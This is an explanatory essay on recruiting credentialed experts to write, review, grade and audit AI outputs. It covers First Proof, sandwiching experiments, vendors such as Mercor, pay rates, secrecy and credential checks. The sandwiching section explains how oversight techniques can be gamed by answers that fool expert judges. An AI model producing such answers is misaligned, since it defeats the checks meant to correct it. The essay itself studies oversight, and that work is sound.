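# Recruiting credentialed domain experts to oversee AI outputs

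## What expert overseers do and why they are needed

Expert oversight of AI means employing domain experts, people with advanced training or professional experience in a field, to judge whether an AI system's answers in that field are right. AI companies, academic groups and testing organisations use them to write difficult questions, check questions by other writers, and grade what a model produces. They usually choose these experts by credential, a checkable sign of expertise such as a degree, licence, post or publication record. Experts are needed because AI systems now answer questions in medicine, mathematics and the sciences that most readers, often including the engineers who built the systems, cannot check themselves.

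The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026) reported that Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries at the top of search results, had advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. This looks sensible to a layperson, because the disease interferes with the digestion of fat and doctors tell many other patients to eat less of it. But Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called the advice "completely incorrect" and potentially dangerous, according to Search Engine Journal. A specialist knows that these patients tend to lose weight and need the calories, and that the remedy for poor digestion is more enzymes rather than less fat. Pancreatic Cancer UK's *What diet should I eat with pancreatic cancer?* accordingly lists no forbidden foods and advises patients to take more replacement enzymes with fattier meals. Google disputed the reporting,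 said many of the examples were based on incomplete screenshots, and maintained that the vast majority of its summaries are factual.

A careful reader could have found the charity's page, but would first have needed a reason to doubt the summary. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) contrasts invented citations, which students can look up, with flawed reasoning, which goes unnoticed because detecting it takes domain expertise. General mathematical or technical ability is not always enough either. In February 2026 OpenAI published its model's attempts at ten research problems in mathematics, one of which it had thought likely correct. Six days later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company withdrew that judgement after commentary from the problem-setters and analysis by other mathematicians.

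### The vocabulary of testing

Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot easily check alone. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) add that the supervision, whether labels, reward signals or critiques, should stay reliable after models pass roughly human-level performance.

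A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score AI systems. One question might ask whether a pancreatic cancer patient who is losing weight should cut down on fat. The reference answer, which the dataset treats as correct, is "no". The rationale is the question author's written explanation of that answer, here that the patient needs the calories and can take enzymes to digest the fat. If the benchmark asks for a paragraph of advice instead of a yes or no, graders need a rubric, which is a list of criteria, often with points. The rubric might award a point for matching the enzyme dose to the meal and deduct one for recommending diet products. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) gave experts a similar list, a structured inventory of errors for checking AI answers about scholarly papers, which appeared to help them notice missing tables, figures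 and sections.

Ground truth is the verdict against which researchers score answers, whether or not it is in fact true. The name promises too much. Had the author of the diet question shared the layperson's assumption, the ground truth would be "yes", and every model that agreed with the specialists would lose a mark. (Later checks of published benchmarks do turn up wrong reference answers.)

### Four jobs

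The same domain expert may write questions, review other people's questions, grade AI outputs and audit finished datasets. These jobs differ in what the expert is given and what they produce. First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on problems mathematicians have solved but not yet published, combines writing, reviewing and grading.

A question writer uses knowledge of the field to write a question, a reference answer and a rationale. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) asked contributors for a problem that needs a nonstandard insight, together with a complete proof of at most eight pages. The proof served as both reference answer and rationale. Before any formal testing, contributors also registered a statement of what was new in the argument and how hard they thought the problem was. They tried their problems on several AI models, which solved none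 of the ten that went into the benchmark.

The reviewer receives this package and returns a judgement, with any needed corrections. In the second batch, one referee suggested by the problem's author read each human proof for clarity and correctness, and some authors then revised their proofs. Because the referee had the author's solution, this review tests whether the argument holds up under careful reading, not whether a second expert would have reached the same answer unaided.

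Graders evaluate a model's output and give it a score or a verdict. Thirty referees graded 39 AI solutions to the ten problems, with at least two referees per solution, without knowing which system had written each one. They placed each solution in one of four classes: essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. Some referees had trouble distinguishing minor revisions from major ones, and the editors offered a test. A revision was minor if the referee would trust a mathematician in the field to repair the gap so completely that nobody would need to review the repair. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade.

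Refereeing an AI proof takes more than comparing it with the reference answer. One system solved a problem on stochastic differential equations differently from the human proof, so the referees had to follow the new argument step by step. They also reported that AI solutions often treated routine steps in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest ones, sometimes citing a paper that did not contain the result. A non-expert who reads such a proof sees mostly the meticulous steps. *First Proof* (2026), the paper that launched the project in February, had already concluded that assessment of such proofs "must at present be done by a human expert".

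An auditor works last, checking a finished set of questions, reference answers or grades, then correcting and counting the errors. In a small audit for *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two mathematically trained authors rechecked every error an AI judge had flagged in a collection of AI-written proofs. The judge had marked three proofs wrong for omitting a case involving cubes, which a longer published proof covered. The auditors cleared all three because the statement did not require that case. They also checked a random sample of 18 of the 371 proofs the judge had classed as correct but genuinely different in approach, because checking only flagged errors cannot reveal those the original grader missed.

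### Sandwiching

Expert verdicts also decide the results of experiments on scalable oversight. Researchers can't tell whether a supervision method works beyond the supervisor's own ability unless someone can check the answers. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a way around this in 2021, called sandwiching. It uses a task at which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The experts first train a model with their own demonstrations and feedback, which sets the standard. People without the expertise then try to reach that standard using a process they can carry out themselves. In one of her examples, the experts are fluent in English and French, and the non-experts know only one of the two languages.

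Bowman and colleagues developed the proposal into two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts try one approach after another until they are convinced that the model performs well. They may question the model freely but may not use any help from the experts, including anything the experts have written. The experts then review the model's behaviour and compare it with that of a model they have carefully supervised themselves. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight technique and repeat the inner loop until they can say whether any technique of that type is sufficient and, if none is, how often it fails and how harmful the failures are likely to be. The aim is a technique that non-experts can apply correctly at the first attempt without an expert check afterwards, because no such check will be available for systems that outperform every expert.

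Cotra's main example was whether a group of non-clinicians could get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. They might put each question to the model in many different ways and accept only answers that it gives consistently and with reasonable-sounding evidence. This method could fail on the pancreatic diet. A model that had learned the common belief about fat might repeat it under every phrasing. The group would then finish the inner loop confident in a wrong answer, and only the expert at the end could record the failure.

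So the experiment is only as reliable as that final verdict. Suppose the experts pass or fail each answer and misjudge a fraction *e* of both right and wrong answers. A technique that yields right answers a fraction *a* of the time will then show a success rate of *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*. With *e* at 10%, a technique that is right 90% of the time scores 82%, one that is right 80% of the time scores 74%, and a perfect one scores 90%. Random errors like these shrink the differences between techniques, but the better one still scores higher as long as the experts are right more than half the time. Errors that the experts share with the model do more damage. If the same plausible falsehood fools both, each mistake raises the measured success rate, and a technique can score well by producing answers that fool experts.

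The first trial of the idea avoided this problem by leaving the experts out. Bowman and colleagues scored participants against the existing reference answers to multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions up to professional level, and the rest came from QuALITY, a reading test on stories of about 5,000 words, for which participants had five minutes. The model was a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant from 2022.

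| Share of answers correct, 2022 | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone, average | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model, average | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Participants with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People and the model together did better than either alone, which was encouraging. The expert row is somewhat doubtful, however, because its MMLU figure was a hypothesised score for a committee of experts, not a measured one. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. When the group's weighted vote on MMLU reached the highest possible confidence, it was right only 81% of the time. Some participants accepted the model's confident but false claims because they knew too little to challenge them.

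These numbers are now out of date. First Proof (2026) reported in October that the best system in its third batch had solved nine of ten research problems in mathematics, and a sandwiching experiment needs experts who are still better than the model. As models improve, researchers must find narrower and more senior experts, or harder tasks. The early gain from simple conversation has not held up well either. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested several forms of assistance in domains where participants were unlikely to know anything the model did not, and found no overall performance advantage for the groups that received them. More recent work again relies on expert judgment. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), users who lack the expertise to specify or check software direct a model that builds it, and experts judge how close the result comes to what the users intended.

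### Credentials as a stand-in for judgement

The direct way to find people whose verdicts deserve this much weight is to give candidates questions with known answers and keep those who score well. At the edge of a field, though, either no one knows the answers or the only people who do are the candidates themselves. Credentials help because someone with no knowledge of the field can check them before any judging begins, and a reader of the finished study can check them again.

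There is some reason to trust credentialed experts. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026) reviews research on expert judgement and cites, for example, diagnostic accuracy above 90% for radiologists within their specialties. That accuracy is tied to the specialty. A dermatologist and a pancreatic surgeon both have medical degrees, which alone don't show which of them to ask about diet. For this reason, First Proof used a more specific criterion than a doctorate and had each problem's author name mathematicians competent to grade it.

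Credentials are also an imperfect guide to ability. Two of the ten people whom Bowman and colleagues hired as non-experts did far better without the model than the others did. One scored 84% on MMLU, against an average of 57%, and the other scored 89% on QuALITY, against an average of 49%. The researchers could not fully rule out cheating but thought the two were unusually talented at trivia and speed-reading. They excluded them because the study was designed for people who lacked the relevant skills. The researchers could detect this ability only because they had reference answers.

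Anyone who relies on a credential needs to know whether it is real, whether it predicts correct judgement on the questions at hand, and what happens when two credentialed people disagree.

The first is a matter of verification, which researchers often leave to a contractor. Bowman and colleagues, for example, had the data-labelling company Surge AI qualify their participants. The second is an empirical matter that a genuine diploma does not settle. The third arises even among highly regarded specialists. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had expert scientists judge criticisms of published papers. One paper studied a distant blazar (a galaxy with a jet of matter pointed towards Earth), and two experts disagreed about a criticism of how it calculated the jet's power.

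Such disagreements affect the ground truth used in later studies. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned the referee reports from First Proof's second batch into a benchmark for automatic proof checkers. It discarded the solutions of one error-ridden system, which left 29 or 30 proofs, and then kept only the 16 on which the referees agreed. This made the labels cleaner, but the benchmark doesn't test checkers on any of the proofs that the experts disagreed about.

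## Where the experts are found

Researchers who leave verification to a contractor, as Bowman and colleagues did, often leave recruitment to it as well. They could instead choose people themselves on an online labour market, or ask academics they already know. The choice affects the hourly cost of expertise and how much the researchers, and later their readers, can find out about the person who wrote or judged an answer.

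Suppose a research team wants fifty hard problems in condensed matter theory, the physics of how large numbers of interacting particles produce effects such as superconductivity. In its brief, the team asks for people who can write such problems, solve them and check each other's solutions.

### Contractor firms

A contractor firm, or data vendor, sells expert work to AI developers and engages the experts as independent contractors. Josh Dzieza's report for The Verge (2026), for which he spoke to more than 30 workers, describes a typical order. A developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry and pays a vendor to find chemists. They work until there is enough material for a batch, then the job stops while the developer examines how the data affected the model. When work resumes, the developer may want something slightly different, such as only organic chemists, in which case everyone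 else leaves the project.

A writer whom Dzieza calls Katya clicked on a recruiting company's LinkedIn post, which led her to the vendor Mercor and an automated video interview. Some weeks later she received an email offering her a job if she signed a contract, submitted to a background check and installed monitoring software. She then joined a chat channel where hundreds of people were already working. Each of them wrote a prompt, an ideal response to it and a rubric for grading other responses. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed it.

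Recruiters contact some candidates first. Nieman Lab (2025) reported that Carla McCanna, a recent journalism graduate, received a message through her university's careers portal from a recruiter at Outlier, Scale AI's platform for contractors. She had no experience of data work, but the recruiter told her that her skills matched a "writing expert role". At Mercor, workers create a profile and browse open positions, and an automated system vets the workers, according to Contrary Research (2026).

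The more senior adverts have demanding requirements. In *Mathematics Domain Expert*, posted on the job board jobRxiv on 31 October 2026, Mercor wanted a PhD, a faculty appointment or equivalent senior research post, a strong publication record and specialisation in at least one area of mathematics. The work includes reviewing AI answers, writing problems with reference solutions, and designing benchmarks, so a single contractor might do most of the jobs of an expert overseer. The board lists the post as part-time at $180,000 to $280,000, which is about $90 to $140 an hour if that is a full-time annual rate. The post is still contract work, and Mercor may end a project early. In another advert, live in December 2026 as *Geophysics Expert* on AITraining.jobs, Mercor offers $80 to $90 an hour for designing and reviewing benchmarks built on real mineral exploration data.

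### Size and clients

Three 19-year-olds founded Mercor in 2023 as a jobs platform that matched engineers abroad with technology companies. They turned to training data when AI developers kept asking for professionals to produce it. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody (2026), announced on 10 November in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. He also wrote that more than five million experts in its network were being paid to train AI models.

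Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026), citing The New York Times, reported in July that Mercor paid more than 30,000 contractors upwards of $4 million a day. That is about $133 each, or an hour and a half of work at $90 an hour. Mercor's *Organizing human intelligence to power the AI economy* gives the same daily total but says it goes to "millions of domain experts". If there were five million, each would receive 80 cents a day. The larger number presumably counts everyone who has joined Mercor or everyone it has ever paid. A team that sends in a brief can expect to draw mainly on the smaller group.

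Most of Mercor's revenue comes from the companies whose models its experts train and test. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models (large general-purpose systems on which other products run), according to a financial document obtained by The Information and summarised in Zhidongxi's *The AI "data factory" behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026, in Chinese). The article lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the younger laboratories Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab as clients. Mercor's fundraising material mentions Citi and two other financial companies. About two-thirds of revenue goes to the contractors, so if that ratio held for every project, an expert earning $90 an hour would cost the client $135.

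Meta used to be a client too. According to Zhidongxi, it suspended its work with Mercor after a supply-chain attack in March 2026 and had not resumed it by late July. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, also reported that Mercor had lost the account because of the breach. Researchers who send unpublished test questions through a vendor depend on the vendor's security to keep the questions from leaking.

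Mercor's competitors make equally grand claims about their workforces. Dzieza reports that Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 degree holders, and that Surge AI advertises Supreme Court litigators and McKinsey principals. Meta invested more than $14 billion in Scale AI in 2025, and Scale's founder left to join Meta. A year later, Scale appointed a former Google Cloud executive to run the company and turned towards selling AI to businesses, as Dina (2026) reported in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*. Handshake, which began as a recruiting service for students, said its annualized revenue had reached $1 billion in April 2026, up from $550 million at the start of the year.

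### Rates by field

Headlines about this work tend to feature the best-paid jobs. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys and $170 for condensed matter specialists. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, summarising a Bloomberg report of November 2025, mentions $1,000 an hour from Surge AI for start-up chief executives and venture capital partners, and gives Mercor's own range for contract work as $20 to $185. Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, described platforms recruiting specialised professionals for $100 an hour or more.

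AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* gives the median advertised rate for each field on each platform. The site collects listings from the platforms' public job boards every hour, and on 4 December 2026 it counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate.

| Field | Highest platform median, per hour | Lowest platform median, per hour | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
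| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 18 |

Part of each gap arises because the platforms recruit in different countries, but gaps remain among roles open to US residents. For those roles, Surge AI's median for law, medicine and finance combined was $300, and Volga Partners' was $24. In mathematics and science, the US median across all platforms was $90, with AfterQuery at $114 and Invisible at $37. These are advertised rates, and contractors' effective rates may be lower because of the unpaid hours that several workers described to Dzieza.

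A credential does not guarantee expert pay. Lindsay, an illustrator in her fifties, joined Mercor after losing most of her usual work, and spent part of her time there labelling the contents of Instagram videos for $21 an hour. A research team that reads "experts recruited through Mercor" in a paper therefore learns little about how difficult the task was or how much it cost.

### Cancelled projects and hurried work

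Managers paused Katya's first project two days after she started, and within days a supervisor said the client had cancelled it. Her next offer came at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes later. In an essay excerpted by Longreads, the screenwriter Ruth Fowler describes seven projects on four platforms that hired her and then let her go between February and April 2026. Workers on Data Annotation Tech, Surge AI's platform, may learn they have lost the job only when their task list is empty. Mercor's spokesperson told Dzieza that contract projects can "extend, pause, or end at any time", and that many complaints came from people who had expected something like a full-time job.

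The interruptions happen largely because developers buy data in batches, often without knowing what they will want next. Vendors keep more people waiting than they need, which costs them nothing because independent contractors aren't paid between tasks. By the time of Dzieza's report, workers had filed three class actions against Mercor in six months, arguing that the company controls them so closely that they are employees. If the courts agree, hiring experts through vendors will become more expensive.

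Pay may also fall for the same work. Lindsay was one of roughly 5,000 people labelling Instagram videos when Mercor closed that project and invited them to a new one, which turned out to be the same job at $16 an hour, 24% less. Nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza interviewed said that demands rose and time limits got shorter as projects went on.

For anyone who uses the resulting data, the time limits matter more than the pay rates. A retail specialist was hired to write requests that a model would fail. Her time limit dropped from eight hours per task to five, and then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software, asked two chatbots how to write a request they couldn't answer, and had another chatbot make the result sound human. The vendors forbid this because they are selling human expertise, but her requests would still have reached the client as expert work. Another contractor,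 afraid of dismissal, stopped the clock whenever he ran over and finished the task unpaid. Any dataset that uses such records to report hours spent per question will understate the time.

A shorter deadline also limits what an honest expert can check. *Human Resources Director* recounts *The Guardian*'s 2025 reporting on raters of Google's AI Overviews, the product that later gave the wrong advice on pancreatic cancer. One rater's time limit fell from 30 minutes to 15, and in those 15 minutes she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words.

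Expert-written questions also take longer to write as models improve. One linguist had been submitting three or four rubrics a week, each for a question that the model failed. By late 2025, the model could find the right papers on any obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about, and he struggled to complete even one rubric a week. At a constant hourly rate, each usable question would have cost three or four times as much.

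### What secrecy does to a methods section

Managers never told Katya whose model she was training. They spoke only of "the client" and gave the project a code name, which Dzieza calls standard practice. Contractors who work out the client's identity may not reveal it, even to colleagues. Some contractors are so afraid of breaking this rule that they invent code names for the code names. One Mercor agreement lets contractors describe their work only in phrases such as "providing expertise in XYZ domain to improve models for a top AI lab".

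The methods section of a scientific paper should let a reader judge, and ideally repeat, what the researchers did. Suppose a developer orders the fifty physics problems from a vendor and publishes them as a benchmark. It can truthfully say that physicists with doctorates wrote the problems and that other physicists reviewed them. The reader can't tell whether three people wrote the problems or thirty, or whether the reviewers had worked on the topic or had trained one of the models under test. Someone who finds a doubtful reference answer has nobody to ask. The physicist who wrote it may never learn that the benchmark exists, and so may never correct the answer.

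Secrecy also makes the usual declaration of interests unreliable, because experts can't declare company ties they don't know about. A contractor who worked on a code-named project may not know whose model it was.

The best evidence that someone judges AI answers well would be a record of having done so, but the contracts stop experts from showing one, so the next team that recruits them has to fall back on their diplomas. Matthew McMullen, who has worked in the data industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that this secrecy gives the AI laboratories their power over prices, because workers who cannot prove what they have done cannot ask to be paid for it.

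Some of the damage is avoidable. The vendor knows who its contractors are and pays each of them, so it could give every expert a code and supply their field, qualification and hours. The developer could then publish the codes of the experts who wrote and reviewed each question, without naming anyone. A research team has to ask for this in the original brief, since the people who did the work may have left the project by the time the paper is ready.

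### Freelance and participant markets

On a freelance market such as Upwork, the research team recruits experts itself by posting its brief as a job, and freelancers reply with proposals. Their profiles show past work and ratings from earlier clients, and the team can interview them, agree a price and give them a small first task before committing to more. The expert normally knows who the client is and can ask what an ambiguous instruction means. The researchers know which person wrote which answer. They also have to read every application, which a contractor firm would do for them, and know enough about the field to tell a good application from a bad one.

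Prolific's founders built it for academic studies that need many participants. Members answer questions about their education and occupation, and researchers filter by the answers. A team that needs nurses posts its study to members who match, sets the payment, and sees an identification code instead of a name for each participant. The codes let researchers follow a participant through one study and exclude that person from the next, but an outside reader can't use them to look the person up. Prolific also offers specialist pools for AI work.

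Filters of this kind work much better for common professions than for rare ones. Let *p* be the share of members who have the qualification and *f* the share of the others who wrongly claim it. The genuine share of those who pass the filter is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Suppose a pool has 100,000 members, and one in 200 of those without a given qualification claims it, dishonestly or by mistake. If 2,000 of the members are nurses, about 490 others will pass as nurses, and about four-fifths of the group will be genuine. If only 50 are condensed matter theorists, about 500 others will pass, and about ten out of eleven people in the group will lack the qualification.

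A specialist pool that checks documents would lower *f* and help a great deal, but it can't supply theorists who never joined, and a physicist with a university post has little reason to look for work on a participant market. For the fifty problems, the researchers would do better to post the job publicly and write to suitable people themselves, which is close to the academic route. A participant market is well suited to the non-expert side of a sandwiching experiment because it can supply large numbers of people who lack a particular skill.

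### Academic networks

Academics have long recruited one another to referee difficult work. Some benchmark projects issue an open call, as Humanity's Last Exam did by offering prizes for questions from experts anywhere. Others invite particular people. First Proof let each problem's author suggest referees for the solutions. In the smallest projects, researchers use their own staff or do the work themselves. In one case, two mathematically trained authors audited an AI judge's verdicts on proofs.

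Pan, Berg and colleagues (2025) collected problems like those in our example for *CMT-Benchmark*. They argue that ordinary crowdsourcing fails in a field like theoretical condensed matter physics because the expertise is concentrated in small communities. So they assembled an international panel of postdoctoral researchers and professors, and asked each for original problems that a strong graduate student or research assistant in the field should be able to answer.

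The panel worked in a shared Google spreadsheet with a custom extension. A contributor entered a problem, a solution and a rationale, and the extension checked that the grading software could read the answer. This was not trivial in quantum physics, where the order of two symbols in a product can change its meaning. The contributor could then test the problem on four AI models, see their answers graded, and revise the wording until it was unambiguous and the models failed. Once all four had failed, another author reviewed the problem and solution for correctness before they entered the benchmark.

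Each problem took its author hours, and the panel produced fifty, which is few for a benchmark. When a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The best model in the study, GPT-5, solved 30% of the fifty, with a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. The runner-up solved 26%, a difference of two problems that could easily be due to chance. With the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, the standard error would be below one point. A small panel can establish that research-level physics is hard for a given year's models, but it can't rank two similar models with much confidence.

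The title page also shows who was recruited, listing nineteen authors with their institutions, including Rutgers, Cornell, Harvard, ETH Zurich and National Taiwan University, so a reader who doubts an answer knows whom to write to. One author lists Google Research as well as Harvard, which is relevant because the study tested three of Google's Gemini models. Gemini did not obviously benefit, since its best score was 14%. Four of the nineteen belong to the same department at Stanford, as one would expect when researchers recruit through people they know, and close colleagues may share blind spots. As co-authors, the reviewers also had an interest in the benchmark's success, although a published error would embarrass them too.

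The cost of such a panel is hard to express as an hourly rate. Public research agencies in the United States and Switzerland, along with the Sloan Foundation, supported the work. Contributors get their names on a paper, which matters to scientists but not to most nurses or tax accountants, so this way of recruiting works best in fields where people publish.

Pan and colleagues argue that hiring strangers can't work here because of the size of the community, but they did not try both methods and compare the results. Vendors do look for such people. They have advertised for condensed matter specialists and, according to Human Resources Director, for a physicist who works on general relativity and a doctor who knows Rwandan primary care. But an advert is only evidence that someone is looking, and firms that fill these posts can seldom let outsiders check how well they did so.

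### Experts who work for several developers

The vendors draw on overlapping groups of people. Amanda Brown, a biologist at Tarleton State University in Texas, took jobs through both Mercor and Handshake, and Fowler's seven projects came from four platforms. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reported that the same 30,000 or so Mercor professionals were training models for three competing developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

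This creates a problem for testing. Good questions are hard to invent, so an expert who writes training material for one developer might later sell a lightly altered version to a benchmark. The developer's model would then have been trained on near-copies of some test questions. Neither client could detect the overlap, because the contracts stop the expert from telling either about the other. An expert who has spent months writing ideal answers for one company's model may also come to prefer its style and mark its answers generously, even without knowing which model wrote them. How often either happens is unknown.

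Foody writes that Mercor uses the same experts and evaluation methods in its work for AI laboratories and for other businesses, and he presents this as an advantage because each side improves the other. Mercor also publishes its own benchmarks, the APEX series, which score models made by its largest customers. None of this proves that any score is wrong, but it gives readers more reason to ask who wrote the questions than if the benchmark's publisher sold nothing to the companies being tested.

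Osawa, in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, reported that Mercor wants more clients in Asia, including Chinese AI developers. The founders of Micro1 and Scale AI then criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese customers, according to Kulikova (2026), in *AI-market billionaires fall out over Mercor* (in Russian). Foody denied that Mercor was helping anyone copy the models of OpenAI and Anthropic. His critics founded rival companies, so they have an interest in the dispute, as he does.

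Academics may also consult for an AI company or hold a second post there, but in their case journals and universities expect them to disclose it. The table compares the recruitment routes on disclosure and the other points a research team has to weigh.

| | Contractor firms | Freelance and participant markets | Academic networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Platform medians from about $20 to $180 an hour, depending on field, plus the firm's share (about a third of revenue at Mercor) | A rate that the team sets or negotiates, plus the platform's fee | Often authorship or prizes; grants and universities pay the salaries |
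| Speed | Fast once the firm has a pool, but projects can stop without notice | Fast for common professions; slower when the team has to read applications | Slow; contributors have other duties, and one problem can take hours |
| Reach into narrow fields | Wide advertising, with results that outsiders can seldom check | Weak, because false matches outnumber real ones in rare specialties | Strong where the organisers know the field; weak outside academia |
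| Traceability of individuals | The firm knows who they are; readers rarely do | The team knows a freelancer's profile or a participant's code | High when contributors sign the paper |
| Conflicts of interest | Experts may serve several developers without knowing which | Other clients are possible, and the team can ask about them | Company posts are usually declared; colleagues review colleagues |

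## Checking credentials, and what a credential predicts

A contractor firm has to check its experts' identity and expertise, even though it knows their names and pays them every week. Some applicants borrow or buy a real expert's account. Others inflate a CV, for example by presenting a six-week placement as a specialism. Real experts can also cheat, by giving the task to a chatbot and charging for their own judgement. It is hard to say how common any of this is, because undetected cases aren't counted.

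Suppose a team wants to grade AI advice on diet for people with pancreatic cancer, and an applicant says she is a gastroenterologist who has spent ten years in a pancreatic unit. The cheapest checks involve looking at her papers, and the most expensive involve watching her work.

### Documents and records

An identity document ties an applicant to a name but doesn't show what they know about their field. On Outlier, Scale AI's platform, workers must submit their documents and a video of their face to the verification firm Persona, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. The video matters because pictures of documents are easy to obtain. Smalley (2026), in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans*, reported that a dark-web market was selling access to scans of Canadian and American licences, and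 that IDScan, which verifies identities for other companies, had confirmed a hack. A matching face shows only who opened the account. The owner can pass the check and then sell the password, so it is worth repeating the check later.

Medical regulators publish registers of licensed doctors, often with their specialties, and a university can confirm a degree if the graduate consents. A register entry shows that a doctor of that name is licensed. It doesn't show that the applicant is that doctor, and an impostor would probably use a real doctor's name, so the check is reliable only if the team has already verified the applicant's identity. Most of the CV can't be checked against the register either. If an applicant says she spent ten years in a hospital's pancreatic unit, only the hospital can confirm it. Many fields, such as condensed matter theory, have no licence, so the team can look up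 only the degree.

An email address at a university or hospital shows that the applicant currently has an account there. Checking it takes almost no effort, since the team just emails a code and the applicant sends it back. But students, administrators and visitors have these addresses too, while a retired consultant or a doctor in private practice may have none. A team that requires such an address will turn away qualified people, and an impostor could still pass with help from a friend at the hospital.

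Publications show a candidate's specialty more precisely than a degree does. Ten papers on pancreatic disease are better evidence of expertise in it than a medical degree. But a candidate may be confused with a researcher of the same name, and the fortieth author of a clinical trial may have only recruited patients. Anyone can also list someone else's papers on a CV. The team can guard against this by writing to the author at the address printed in the paper and asking whether they applied for the job. Many excellent clinicians have never published anything, so a lack of papers is weak evidence against a candidate.

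### Interviews, trial tasks and monitoring

None of these checks tests the ability the team is paying for. In its jobRxiv advert for senior mathematicians, Mercor asks for the judgement "to tell a sound argument from a plausible-sounding wrong one", which no registrar can certify.

An interview at least makes the applicant talk about her field. Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, an advert for less specialised work at $50 to $60 an hour, describes a typical process. Applicants send a CV, spend about three minutes with an AI interviewer that assesses their research and reasoning skills, and then complete a brief paid assessment. An automated interviewer can put the same questions to thousands of people at any hour, but a three-minute interview mostly measures how fluently someone speaks, and an applicant can read fluent answers from a chatbot on a second screen.

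Human interviewers are not obviously better. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes how Daniel Kahneman, as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, assessed candidates for officer training through field tests and a personal interview. He felt sure he could predict how each would perform, and still felt sure after results from the officer school showed that the assessments had negligible predictive value. A specialist could do better by asking the gastroenterologist a specific question, such as what she would try if a patient on enzymes kept losing weight. A recruiter usually can't tell whether the answer to such a question is good.

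A paid trial task tests applicants on the work itself. The applicant grades, say, five AI answers on diet, and a specialist whom the team already trusts reviews her grades. Paying makes sense because the people with the least spare time are often the ones the team wants. The trial fails if another person or a chatbot does it for her, and chatbots are cheap, quick and often right. The team can catch applicants who copy from a chatbot by choosing questions that current models get wrong, but such questions become harder to find with each new model, and someone still has to know the right answers.

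People may also work hard during the trial and put in less effort afterwards. To catch this, the team can mix hidden questions with known answers into the ordinary work. These measure accuracy on the job, but slowly. An expert who is right 80% of the time will average 80% on twenty hidden questions, with a standard error of 9 percentage points, so the team can't reliably distinguish her from someone who is right 90% of the time. If one task in ten is a hidden question, she has to complete 200 tasks to answer those twenty, and a tenth of the budget pays for answers the team already had. Workers may recognise the questions and warn one another. A chatbot that can answer the questions will also pass. If the team's "known" answer is wrong, experts who answer correctly will be marked wrong.

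Complaints that Reuters saw describe up to 19 trackers monitoring Outlier's workers, including some that log keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Bot Mutiny reports that researchers at DiPLab in Paris could turn the resulting file into a video of a whole session. Such a record may show that a worker pasted in a long answer all at once, but it won't show whether they used a phone, and an expert who spends an hour working on paper will look idle. The retail specialist who used chatbots to write her requests switched the monitoring software off.

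### What the checks cost the experts

The privacy group noyb filed those complaints in four European countries on 27 October 2026. Its *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* objects to the biometric checks as well as the tracking, and argues that both violate the workers' right to data protection. Scale says it discloses its practices and requires contributors' consent, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). That consent carries less weight, though, when contributors would lose the work by refusing.

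Whatever regulators decide, the material a firm collects can be stolen. In its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter dated 25 June, Mercor told affected experts that an intruder had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded personal information about them. The intruder got in through malware planted in LiteLLM, a software tool that Mercor used. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after this attack. Mercor offered two years of free credit monitoring.

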